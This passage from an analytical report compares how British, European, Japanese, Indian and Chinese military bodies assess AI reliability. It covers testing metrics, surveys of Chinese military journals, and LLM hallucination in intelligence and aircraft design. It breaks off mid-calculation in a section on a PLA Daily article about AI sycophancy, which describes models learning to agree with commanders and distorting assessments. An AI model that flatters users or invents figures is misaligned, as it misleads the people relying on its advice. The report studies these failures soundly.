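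Two outside reviewers, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examined the directive's requirements in 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. One is judging whether evidence and argument are adequate, for which the directive sets no pass marks. Contracts are another weak point. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own, as Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. Without suitable terms, the navy in the sonar example could notice its software getting worse but have no right to the data needed to retrain it.

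The second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance on how to comply, is not public, though the Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources* notes that this may change. The centre's *The UK's AI Principles* says that the second part includes a library of earlier military uses of AI, with the ethical concerns each raised and the remedies people thought appropriate, and a primer of five questions for new projects. If the ministry has set numerical thresholds for particular kinds of system, they are probably in that library.

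The centre has published training cards, made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, that give some idea of the guidance. *Measuring Reliability* is firmer than JSP 936 in stating that AI must perform at least as reliably as the people or systems it replaces. Its advice on generative AI is weaker. It mentions measures of fluency, coherence and fit with the user's intent, and treats adjustment to a user's preferences as a sign of adaptability. But a hallucinated intelligence report can be fluent and coherent, and a model that adjusts its answers to please its user is close to sycophancy. The companion card, *Measuring Robustness*, is more practical. It recommends testing with degraded, spoofed and conflicting inputs, and giving the system a fallback, such as a safe mode or a handover to a human operator.

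The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has also issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, it supplies templates for the evidence that JSP 936 calls for. A "model card" records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A "system card" does the same for the larger system around it, which matters because some failures arise only when parts interact. These cards are a useful addition because an assessor can see at once if one is blank. The handbook also sets out which evidence a team needs at each stage and when to refer a problem upwards. The part on law and ethics was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

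### The European white paper, from scenario to metric

The European Defence Agency helps EU governments cooperate on military research and equipment, but it can't order their armed forces to test anything. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes its own approach as "food for thought". Ten of the sixteen named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the agency. EU defence ministries approved the text before publication.

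This makes the white paper unusually good evidence of what European arms engineers expect to go wrong, in a form that ministries were willing to approve. It also recommends new testing infrastructure, a repository of AI risks, and a standard way to evaluate general-purpose generative models for defence. The authors' employers could reasonably hope to be paid for some of that work. Still, the last recommendation implies that Europe has no such standard, a gap also found in the American testing documents.

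An annex applies the ideas to imagined cases, including the failure of a decision-support system. In that case, a network of radars, cameras and microphones monitors a country's airspace for hostile drones. AI selects which sensors to use, and the network tracks the drones and instructs weapon stations to destroy them. When a fault or a lost connection removes some of the sensors, operators who have grown used to the full picture have to piece it together by talking to one another. Their workload rises, decisions take longer, and people may die as a result.

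The AI in this scenario makes no mistake, but people may lose the skill of working without it. A perfectly accurate system would make this problem worse. The European Defence Agency concludes that operators need frequent training both with and without the network, under different combinations of failure. A unit could test this now by switching off two radars during an exercise.

The case then lists the properties at risk by code. A second annex from the European Defence Agency defines each property and proposes a way to measure it. The chain for five of the properties is as follows.

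| Property at risk | Meaning in the annex | Proposed metric |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Quick recovery after an incident | Mean time to recovery |
| Reliability | Consistently correct results in operation | Five tests on familiar, unfamiliar and hostile data |
| Robustness | Intended performance "under any circumstances" | Measure delays and errors, introduce errors, simulate attacks |
| Dependability | Performance as and when required | Failure rates and number of faults |
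| Observability | How far outputs reveal a system's internal state | None |

The resilience metric is easy to use and easy to misread. If the network goes down ten times, nine times for a minute and once for two hours, the mean time to recovery is

(9 × 1 + 1 × 120) ÷ 10 = 12.9 minutes.

A commander might accept 13 minutes, but an enemy would exploit the two-hour gap, so the longest outage matters at least as much as the average. The metric also leaves out failures that nobody notices, such as a network that stays online but labels every drone as a bird.

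Reliability has the best-developed tests. For the drone network, testers would start with drones and weather like those in the training data, then vary both slightly. Next, they would show the system a type of aircraft that was not in the training data and see whether it recognised the data as unfamiliar. They would check whether it was right about 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. Finally, they would alter the inputs as an enemy might. This is close to a complete test plan for brittleness, but it lacks pass marks. The annex takes the five tests from "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability", an article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By contrast, no system could meet the annex's definition of robustness, because no test can cover "any circumstances".

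About a third of the properties in the annex have no metric, including predictability and autonomy. Others have metrics that don't measure the property itself. For "governability", the annex borrows a NATO principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The suggested measures include data quality, security incidents and surveys of stakeholder satisfaction, but not the obvious test, which is how long an operator takes to switch the system off. The closest measure is the time an organisation takes to respond to an incident.

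The annex handles rare targets better. Where one class is scarce, it recommends replacing accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct alerts ÷ (2 × correct alerts + false alerts + missed targets).

The earlier detector, with 95 correct alerts, 495 false ones and 5 missed targets, has an F1 score of 190 ÷ (190 + 495 + 5), or about 0.28 out of 1. The score still depends on the mix of test data: it would be 0.95 if half the objects were targets. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which a commander aiming weapons may not want.

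The European list includes one political property, "sovereignty", which means that a technology should support the independence of the EU and its member states. The white paper's first recommendation is about managing AI's effects on sovereignty, but the annex offers no metric for it either. The White House memorandum of June 2026 raised a similar worry about suppliers. A European government's supplier may well be American, so a change of policy in Washington could have the same effect as a technical fault.

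### Japan and India

Japan differs most sharply from American practice on lethal autonomous weapons. Its Ministry of Defense adopted the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* on 6 June 2025. Under the guideline, the ministry will not permit research or development of lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which draws on reports in two Japanese newspapers. The American directive provides a route for approving such weapons. Japanese projects go through a three-stage review covering risk, law and technology, and human responsibility must be clear.

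The ban is firmer than a principle, but applying it depends on what counts as human intervention. A sailor might switch on a ship's missile defences, which then pick out incoming missiles faster than he could. A reviewer could argue either that he intervened by switching them on or that he never intervened. The American directive exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review.

Enforcement may be the harder problem. The Japan Times points out that objectivity is difficult to ensure because ministry officials screen the projects. It also notes that the guideline's effect depends on how much companies disclose of the AI data they regard as intellectual property. The Pentagon seems to have expected the same reluctance to disclose when it wrote its manual.

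In *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), Japan's defence minister linked the use of AI to new ways of fighting and to the country's rapidly declining population. A force that needs AI because it is short of people may also struggle to find enough people to supervise it, so the rule on human involvement could become hard to keep.

India is not an American ally by treaty, so any resemblance between its guidance and American documents most likely comes from shared engineering literature rather than alliance policy. In October 2024 the chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of the state's defence research organisation, Samir Kamat, launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ETAI. The Week (2024) lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and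 privacy. Kamat said that reliability and robustness were essential to prevent mission failures and unintended consequences, and Chauhan stressed resistance to enemy attack, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. Officials tend to praise the product at a launch, but both men chose to talk about systems failing in battle rather than about ethics.

Human responsibility is not among the five headings, though Britain lists it among its ethical principles and Japan requires it in its projects. The detailed criteria may still cover it. The headings are statements of principle, and nobody can test a system for "transparency" until someone specifies who must be able to see what. The Week reports that separate guidelines set out specific measures for developers at each step of building a system. Any testable requirements would be in those guidelines.

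Whether the framework affects what India buys will depend on the offices that write the specifications. Gowri (2025) notes in an Indian air-power journal that the armed forces standardise their requirements through the defence ministry's Directorate of Standardisation. If that office's standard for drone cameras included, for example, a minimum detection rate in monsoon rain, a supplier would have to meet it to win the contract.

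## Chinese engineering and military journals

As of 2024, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, the Chinese term for warfare in which AI plays a central part, and Bresnick considers the definitions of the term deliberately vague. The PLA has nevertheless made 2035 a milestone for modernisation, with intelligentization as one of the pillars, according to Yuan (2026). Chinese officers, engineers and academics have written thousands of articles about future warfare. Outsiders depend largely on these articles to learn how these groups expect AI to fail, and what they conclude varies a good deal depending on which articles they choose.

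### The worries in 59 articles

Bresnick is a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 and read 130 of them in full. He then concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA affiliates and defence-industry staff wrote most of these. He logged the concerns and recommendations in each.

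Most of these writers want the PLA to have AI, and many think it offers a chance to overtake the United States. Most also believe the Americans are ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI "is still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks is probably an overstatement.

Bresnick lists 20 examples of their complaints about the technology's trustworthiness. Eight concern explainability, including a warning about using poorly explainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Four concern predictability, three reliability, two control, two robustness and one bias. These counts are at best a rough guide to emphasis, because the near-identical wording of some examples suggests that one article often supplied several.

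Writers in these journals argue that people may be unable to restrain AI systems completely, and that losing control of one could escalate a crisis. Their concern about reliability is that a weapon could misjudge a situation and start a war between great powers. They are also aware of automation bias and adversarial inputs. Some explain that Chinese hypersonic missiles work partly because their flat trajectories and small radar and heat signatures confuse American sensors, and worry that decoys and camouflage could confuse Chinese sensors too.

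Most of these complaints would fit any civilian paper on machine learning, but the ones about data are more specific. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data exists only on paper, so other parts of the force cannot use it to train models. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers lack combat data, and some authors concede that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. A recogniser's training data from exercises might include many Chinese destroyers playing the enemy and very few American ones. This is a concern about distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and the conditions of use, though the authors may not use the term.

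Even a war would not fully solve the problem. Some authors point out that fog of war and enemy deception make it hard to label battlefield data credibly. If nobody knows whether a burning vehicle was a tank or a decoy, a model cannot learn the difference from a picture of it. These authors suggest using simulated data, methods that need few training examples, and transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on a similar problem. They also want help from commercial data firms. Other authors in the same group complain that simulation is slow and expensive, and that data from training environments may not resemble the next war.

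Authors expect jamming to cut the links between drones and their operators, and some conclude that drones need more autonomy so that they can carry on alone. Distrust of AI is a reason to keep the operator, but the operator can't help if the link is down. Other authors would rather spend the money on better networks, which seems more consistent with doubting the algorithms.

Several authors say that the PLA lacks standards for collecting data, for deep learning, and for uncrewed boats and submarines. One describes development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". This affects reliability because a PLA system may combine one institute's sensor with another's data link and a third's software, and without common standards some faults will appear only when engineers connect the parts.

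Writers in these journals concluded that testing an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario is infeasible, some years before the same conclusion appeared in the Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook. They add that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that nobody has a settled way to measure how intelligent a system is. Their proposals include dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, simulation frameworks, and standard datasets for missiles that use AI. Some want every supplier to test its own component before the components are combined, with a drone tested alone and then as part of its swarm. Standard datasets that developers can see would not replace a hidden test set like the one the Pentagon's manual requires.

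### How the search shaped the findings

Bresnick searched titles and abstracts by computer for seven pairs of terms. Six paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and the seventh paired "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". People who write about deterrence tend to worry about escalation, so the choice of terms probably inflated his finding that most of the scholars he cites expect emerging technologies to harm strategic stability. It is much less likely to have produced the complaints about paper records, poor sensors or missing standards, because he didn't search for those subjects.

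The size of the bias is unknown because Bresnick does not report how many articles each pair brought in. "Weapon" is a common word and may have accounted for most of them. The affiliations suggest that it did, because they include institutes of mechanical engineering and microelectronics, whose staff seldom write about nuclear strategy.

His appendix also gives the same Chinese word for "nuclear weapons" as for "deterrence". This may be only a printing error, which would not have affected the search. Even if the search used the wrong word, it would have missed few articles, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapons" contains the word for "weapons", and the last pair of search terms would have found any of those articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

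Bresnick's sample has a more serious gap in engineering papers. The abstract of a paper on recognising ships in sonar data may use "neural network" and "target" but none of the search terms. Such a paper would probably report which sensor fails and by how much. The sample therefore probably has too many overviews and too few papers by people who have watched a particular model fail.

The way the articles were selected also limits the findings. Bresnick chose 59 of the 130 articles because they discussed barriers. The other 71, or 55%, did not. His finding that a majority question whether AI is ready for responsible use therefore applies only to experts who discuss its shortcomings, not to Chinese experts in general.

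Bresnick did the sorting and the reading alone, so there is no way to tell how much depended on his judgment. Suppose a second analyst had sorted the same 130 articles, had also put 59 of them in the barriers pile, and had agreed with him on 110, or 85%. Two people choosing 59 articles at random would agree about 50% of the time, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures only the agreement beyond chance:

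κ = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

That would be a respectable result. Stock sentences such as "reliability needs further improvement" would be the difficult cases, because one reader might read them as reporting a barrier and another as padding.

The same goes for Bresnick's rule that a recommendation counts as an admission of weakness. He doesn't say how many of the 59 articles openly criticise Chinese capabilities and how many only recommend research, so readers can't exclude the doubtful cases. He mostly describes frequency with words like "some" and "several". He is more exact when he writes that "at least one" expert explicitly advises caution in applying military AI, which is a low number for a literature so often cited as evidence of Chinese caution.

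### Other readings of the same journals

An earlier CSET review, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by similar kinds of writer. It also reports a shortage of data and fears of adversarial inputs, cyberattack and miscalculation. This agreement makes it less likely that the later findings were one reader's invention, although CSET produced both reviews and their periods overlap in 2020. The earlier articles put more emphasis on computing power and on service members' lack of the technical knowledge to use AI.

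CSET also found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections of US investment. It compares their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans overestimated the Soviet arsenal. If Chinese authors measure the PLA against an overestimated American force, they overstate the PLA's relative weakness. They also frequently cite the gap with the United States as a reason to invest faster, so they have a motive to exaggerate it.

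*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University, takes a broader sample. It covers all 140 articles in the same Chinese database from 1988 to 2022 that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The tone is very different from the tone of Bresnick's sample, because the articles overwhelmingly urge China to adopt AI quickly.

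The Lancaster study reports that "some" Chinese scholars consider military AI necessary despite doubts about its reliability, citing one article, by Liu and Wang in the magazine *Military Digest*. This is sometimes read as a finding about Chinese authors generally, but the researchers counted words, not how many articles raise reliability, so the study cannot show how common the combination is. Its quotations do show why an author might hold both views, since someone who fears that China will fall permanently behind in AI would see an unreliable system as a reason to work faster. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University argued in 2016 that China could recover from falling behind in earlier kinds of military technology, but that with AI "we may never catch up", because a war might not allow the time.

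The clearest dissent in the sample is a 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, also in *Military Digest*. They argue that theories and reforms based on a vague idea of what AI can do would harm the PLA's modernisation, and that introducing AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The Lancaster researchers found few others who agreed.

| Review | Articles | How they entered the sample | Attitude to reliability |
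|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58, from 2016–2020 | On AI and future weapons | Worry about attack and miscalculation |
| Bresnick | 59 out of 130, from 2020–2022 | AI paired with weapons or deterrence, then only articles on barriers | Many specific doubts |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140, from 1988–2022 | "Intelligent" and "military" in the title | Caution rare, urgency common |

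The last two samples come from the same database and overlap in years and journals, yet a reader of only one could conclude that Chinese experts were anxious, and a reader of only the other that they were in a hurry. Papers with "intelligent" and "military" in the title are usually surveys of the whole subject, and people who write such surveys tend to be enthusiasts. Most likely, both attitudes are common and often held by the same people. Finding out how common each is would require a random sample coded by more than one reader.

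### Testing intelligent weapons

Since 2022 Chinese engineers have written more about how to test military AI systems. Jin and Bao (2026), in *基于大模型的智能系统试验数据分析技术初探* ("A preliminary study of large-model-based techniques for analysing test data from intelligent systems"), argue that traditional methods struggle with the volume and variety of data from military AI trials. If a swarm of 50 drones scattered during a test, for example, an engineer might have to work out why from video, radio logs and position records. Jin and Bao propose combining a language model, which would help analyse the records, with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences. In the drone test, this might help show whether jamming or a software fault came first.

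The proposal confirms that people who work on Chinese weapons testing still regard evaluating AI as an unsolved problem. It also introduces a new risk, because a language model could invent a plausible cause for the scattered swarm. Jin and Bao discuss the approach's feasibility and difficulties and offer an overall design, so the paper is not evidence that any Chinese test site works this way.

Its publication date is also misleading, because the journal received the paper in January 2024 but did not publish it until May 2026. Most of the web sources in its bibliography have access dates from December 2023. A few later references show some updating, but the paper largely describes language models as they were just after GPT-4's release. Slow publication is especially a problem in a field where the technology can change so much between submission and print.

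The bibliography opens with papers from American test conferences, including one about how the Pentagon manages its test data, and later cites a US Air Force hackathon on language models and flight tests. So Chinese and American engineers may describe similar problems partly because they read the same papers. If two militaries had each found a fault in their own trials, that would be much better evidence that the fault is common.

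### A chatbot paper misread abroad

All three reviews stop by the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. Foreign interest in Chinese military papers on chatbots grew quickly after that, and foreign readers badly misread one of the first papers to attract wide attention.

In December 2023, researchers at a PLA information engineering university published a paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, a journal that belongs to an institute of the state shipbuilding company. On Friday 12 January 2024, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the paper under a headline that said a Chinese military laboratory's AI had connected to commercial language models for the first time. The story named Baidu, which makes the chatbot Ernie. The following Monday, Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong, their biggest drop since 2022, reducing the company's value by about 36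 billion Hong Kong dollars.

The Pekingnology newsletter article *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the researchers ran no experiment on Ernie or on Spark, another Chinese chatbot, and that the paper therefore shows no link between the companies and the PLA. The South China Morning Post correctly identified the university and the journal as military, but on Pekingnology's account it misreported what the researchers had done. Even an experiment would not have proved that Baidu was cooperating, because a researcher can use a public chatbot without the company's help.

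Investors had taken an article as evidence of conduct, though it showed at most what its writers found interesting. Anyone could have found the error by checking the Chinese original, but the share price had moved by the next trading day.

### Hallucination and the fighter designers

A paper on using language models for open-source intelligence gives firmer evidence that Chinese military researchers worry about chatbots, because its abstract states the problem directly. In *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that the models then in use suffered from "serious" hallucination and were too unreliable to use directly for military intelligence. Two of the six contributors worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The paper appeared in *National Defense Technology*, the journal with the most articles in Bresnick's sample.

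The researchers responded by building a specialised model, ChatBIT. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects and used them to retrain LLaMA-13B, a model released by the American company Meta. In their comparison, ChatBIT scored higher on every measure than Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot of the same size.

The measures, called BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words or phrases in a model's answer also appear in a reference answer, which makes them a poor test for hallucination. If the reference answer is "the radar's range is 300 kilometres" and the model writes "the radar's range is 400 kilometres", five of the six words match. The score on single words is 83%, even though the figure an analyst needs is wrong. Zhang and colleagues identified hallucination as the obstacle, but the results they reported cannot show whether they reduced it.

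Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 review of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, suggests that the concern was fairly widespread. The threat intelligence company read PLA media, research papers, patents and purchasing records, and found PLA-affiliated writers describing both benefits and risks. It judges that the PLA and the defence industry probably recognise the limits of general-purpose models for intelligence work, but cautions that its sources do not necessarily represent official policy. Because the review used purchasing records as well as articles, its findings depend less on what journal editors choose to print.

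The same institutions have continued to adopt the technology. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model trained on another's answers can also learn its false ones. *多模态大模型在军事智能中的研究与启示* (Lei, Wu and Wang, 2026), whose first author works in a PLA unit in Urumqi, examines how the PLA might use models that handle both pictures and text in future combat.

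In 2026, engineers at the Chengdu aircraft institute of AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, published a paper warning about AI hallucination in defence intelligence. The institute worked on the J-20 stealth fighter and the newer J-36. Antipov (2026) summarises their argument in *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* ("AI hallucinations have reached military aviation"), a Russian trade-press article.

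Before designers draw an aircraft, they study the threats it will meet: where enemy radars are, how far they can detect, which frequencies they use, and how far missiles reach. These threats determine how stealthy the aircraft must be, which sensors it carries and how far it must fly. If a language model invents a radar's range, the designers may shape the aircraft around a false figure. The figure will look right because it is believable and comes with correct technical vocabulary.

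A modest error can be expensive. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much signal it reflects. Designers who want to stay undetected up to a given distance, and who believe a radar's range is 20% longer than it is, will therefore aim for a cross-section smaller than necessary by a factor of

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

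The designers would be trying to halve the aircraft's reflection unnecessarily, probably adding weight or expense or reducing payload. An understated range would be worse, because the aircraft would be visible to a radar its designers believed it could avoid. Testing the finished aircraft against the original requirements would not reveal the mistake, because the requirements themselves would be wrong.

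According to Antipov, the engineers also warn of errors at later stages of the work. A model may recommend a material that cannot bear the repeated loads on a part, propose a manoeuvre the aircraft cannot perform, or plan a route longer than the aircraft's combat radius. In intelligence reports it may invent bases, units or troop movements, and a simulation that uses those reports will calculate the strength of forces that do not exist. The paper cites a strike with many casualties in which a machine had rated the target a priority and the intelligence was out of date, so that one error appeared to confirm the other.

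They recommend several layers of checking, with models comparing their answers against verified military databases and specialised knowledge bases, and users asking more precise questions. This would probably catch invented figures for equipment already in the databases. It would help less with a new enemy radar that nobody has measured, though engineers would most want a model's estimate in such cases.

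Checking everything by hand would remove most of the time saved, as Antipov notes, and checking a sample leaves most errors in place. If ten of the 500 figures in a file are false, an analyst who checks 50 at random will find one false figure on average and miss nine. She also has about a one in three chance of finding none and concluding that the file is clean.

These details come at second or third hand. Antipov links to an American news site, and MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), a post on an aviation blog, cites a South China Morning Post report of 19 August. The blog dates the paper to 20 June and says it appeared in a journal run by Norinco, a state arms maker. It also quotes an engineer in English, though some of the quoted sentences read more like a reporter's summary. The newspaper's record on Chinese science is another reason for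 caution. Besides the Baidu story, Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* criticises its coverage of a cable-cutting device and reviews eight other stories.

The central claim is still easy to believe because it is modest, matches what Zhang and colleagues wrote two years earlier, and describes a fault that any chatbot user can observe. The examples about metal fatigue and flight routes are less certain, because a journalist could have added or expanded them to explain the argument.

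The engineers' employer, the Chengdu institute, has reasons beyond aircraft design to take the problem seriously. EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 Mighty Dragon's Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”*, which also draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that the institute had built its own language model for electronic-warfare drones.

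## The Chinese military's own newspaper

An article in a Chinese engineering journal mostly represents its author's views. *PLA Daily* (*Jiefangjun Bao*) has more authority because it is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands China's armed forces. An English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an essay from *PLA Daily*, includes background on the newspaper. It dates from 1956 and has been publicly distributed since 1987, and its readers are mainly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police. Editors check each article against the positions of the military and the party.

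The newspaper's articles therefore show what the military allows its members to read and repeat, but not what officers think privately, because an officer who disagreed with the official line could not say so there. Much of the writing on AI and command also consists of signed essays, which are not orders. One essay shows only that the editors found a view acceptable, but hundreds of articles taking the same line over eight years are evidence that the military has chosen to keep that position.

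### Who has the final say

The largest study of these articles is by Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) started with more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then sorted these by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, without hand coding. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

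| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the 3.4-fold rise comes from the growth in writing about AI. If the share of AI articles that include the assertion had stayed at its 2018 level, about 117 articles would have included it in 2025. Wider coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and a stronger tendency to include the assertion accounts for the other 36. If each article were an independent draw, a gap this large between the two shares would occur by chance about one time in ten.

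Articles that link AI to command are a better basis for comparison, since a report on a supply drone would rarely need to discuss a commander's authority. Lim says the number of these articles roughly tripled over the same period. Relative to that increase, the assertion became only about 13% more common (3.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.13). The newspaper has kept its position as its coverage of AI grew, which supports Lim's main point, but it has not become much more insistent.

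Keyword rules also make some mistakes that a human reader would avoid. They could count an article about American policy as a statement of the Chinese position because it contains "human-in-the-loop", and they could miss an article that makes the point in unusual words. Lim accepts that his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way and are not a close reading of each article.

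The reasons given for human command matter more here than the counts, because only some of those reasons concern reliability. An article published on New Year's Eve 2024 described the PLA's preferred model as "humans plan and AI executes", according to PTI's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*. The article argued that leaving the final decision to commanders would protect against errors caused by AI's "black-box nature". Rong and Hu, who teach at the PLA's National Defence University, similarly expect opaque, unpredictable systems and people's inexperience with them to produce an "artificial intelligence fog". They also worry that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident enough to gamble on war.

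Lim emphasises a different justification, that only a human can bear responsibility for war. That argument would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, a *PLA Daily* article of 3 December 2026 on how commanders should respond to algorithms, also lists ultimate responsibility among the things that make human judgment irreplaceable. The number of articles that affirm human command is therefore a poor measure of how far the PLA distrusts the technology.

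Lim uses the counts to dispute a theory about Xi's motives. Bresnick and two colleagues argued from PLA purchasing requests that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for an officer corps they regard as "weak and inexperienced". Lim found almost no support for this idea in *PLA Daily*, and concludes that if leaders did substitute AI for officers, they would be imposing it on the military against its stated position. He also found that operational arguments for human command appear more than 20 times as often as arguments about party control, though he warns that operational language can serve political ends.

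His conclusion about imposition is the weakest part of the argument. Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper and could presumably change its line if he objected. Xi may also see no contradiction, since software can do most of a staff's analysis while a commander still signs the order. Other official publications are also less strict. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's army engineering university, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that AI should automate decision-making in real time, according to a Ukrainian news article (Sizov, 2026).

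### What the newspaper leaves out about data

About 340 of the articles in Lim's collection link AI to the quality of its data. There were nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The articles warn, for example, that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. They also describe brittleness as a trap of "high score, low ability" that comes from narrow training data.

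The newspaper also covers dishonest data. The phrase for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Publicity for those rules probably explains some of the increase.

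Officers have had a strong incentive to report good news. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven members remain, one of them Xi. An officer who has seen his superiors removed may well exaggerate his unit's readiness.

Suppose a brigade has 100 missile launchers, of which 70 work, and reports that 90 do. A planning program that relies on the report will assign 20 launchers that cannot fire. If the program's developers also had accurate exercise results, they could train it to discount such reports. If the brigade fabricated those results too, the false records would match and the program could not detect the problem.

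Lim applies this argument only to systems that depend on human reporting, such as planning tools that use readiness, supply or personnel records. An image recogniser trained on satellite pictures would be much less affected. The problem is therefore worst for the systems most likely to advise senior commanders.

Well over a hundred articles discuss AI and data integrity together, but Lim found none that connects political pressure to misreport with the data that military AI learns from. He tried several combinations of search terms, and the matches concerned civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering or technical flaws in datasets. Analysts abroad can write about the subject freely. For example, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had already discussed China's reliance on AI alongside a system in which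 subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders.

Lim offers two readings of the silence. The weaker reading is that Chinese military professionals may see the connection but cannot publish it, because they would be blaming Xi's purge for corrupting the data. The stronger reading is that nobody has noticed the connection. Lim says open sources cannot show which is correct, and he doesn't rely on the stronger reading.

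The weaker reading is more plausible. The commission's rules show that it knows units fabricate results, and the newspaper's contributors know that models depend on their data, so the two facts are easy to connect. An author might also have hinted at the link in language too indirect for a keyword search to find. Lim is right that an army can't debate a problem in its press if it can't name it there, but the PLA could still discuss the problem in classified reports, which a study of a newspaper would not detect.

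The newspaper can also print a partial remedy without mentioning the political cause. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) describes a Rocket Force brigade that used to assess its training partly by impression. The brigade now has an AI system that analyses training data and shows which teams reacted slowly or coordinated badly. If the data comes straight from the equipment, officers have less opportunity to inflate the score. The article presents the system as a better way to train and does not suggest that anyone had been dishonest.

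### The article on sycophancy

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article warning about sycophancy in AI models. According to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article called the tendency a "severe threat" as the military comes to rely more on automated systems. The article attributes it to how developers train models and to user feedback. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree with users even when they are plainly wrong.

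According to the article, the result is an "information cocoon" in which the model reinforces a commander's prejudices. The model may distort an assessment to support a choice he has already made, and leave out the alternatives. The article lists command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and predicts more tactical and strategic miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

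A simple calculation shows how flattery does harm even when much of the advice is correct. A commander believes his plan has a 60% chance of working and asks a model to assess it. Say an honest model endorses 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Its endorsement should raise his confidence to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%.

A sycophantic model endorses 98% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. Its endorsement should raise his confidence only to

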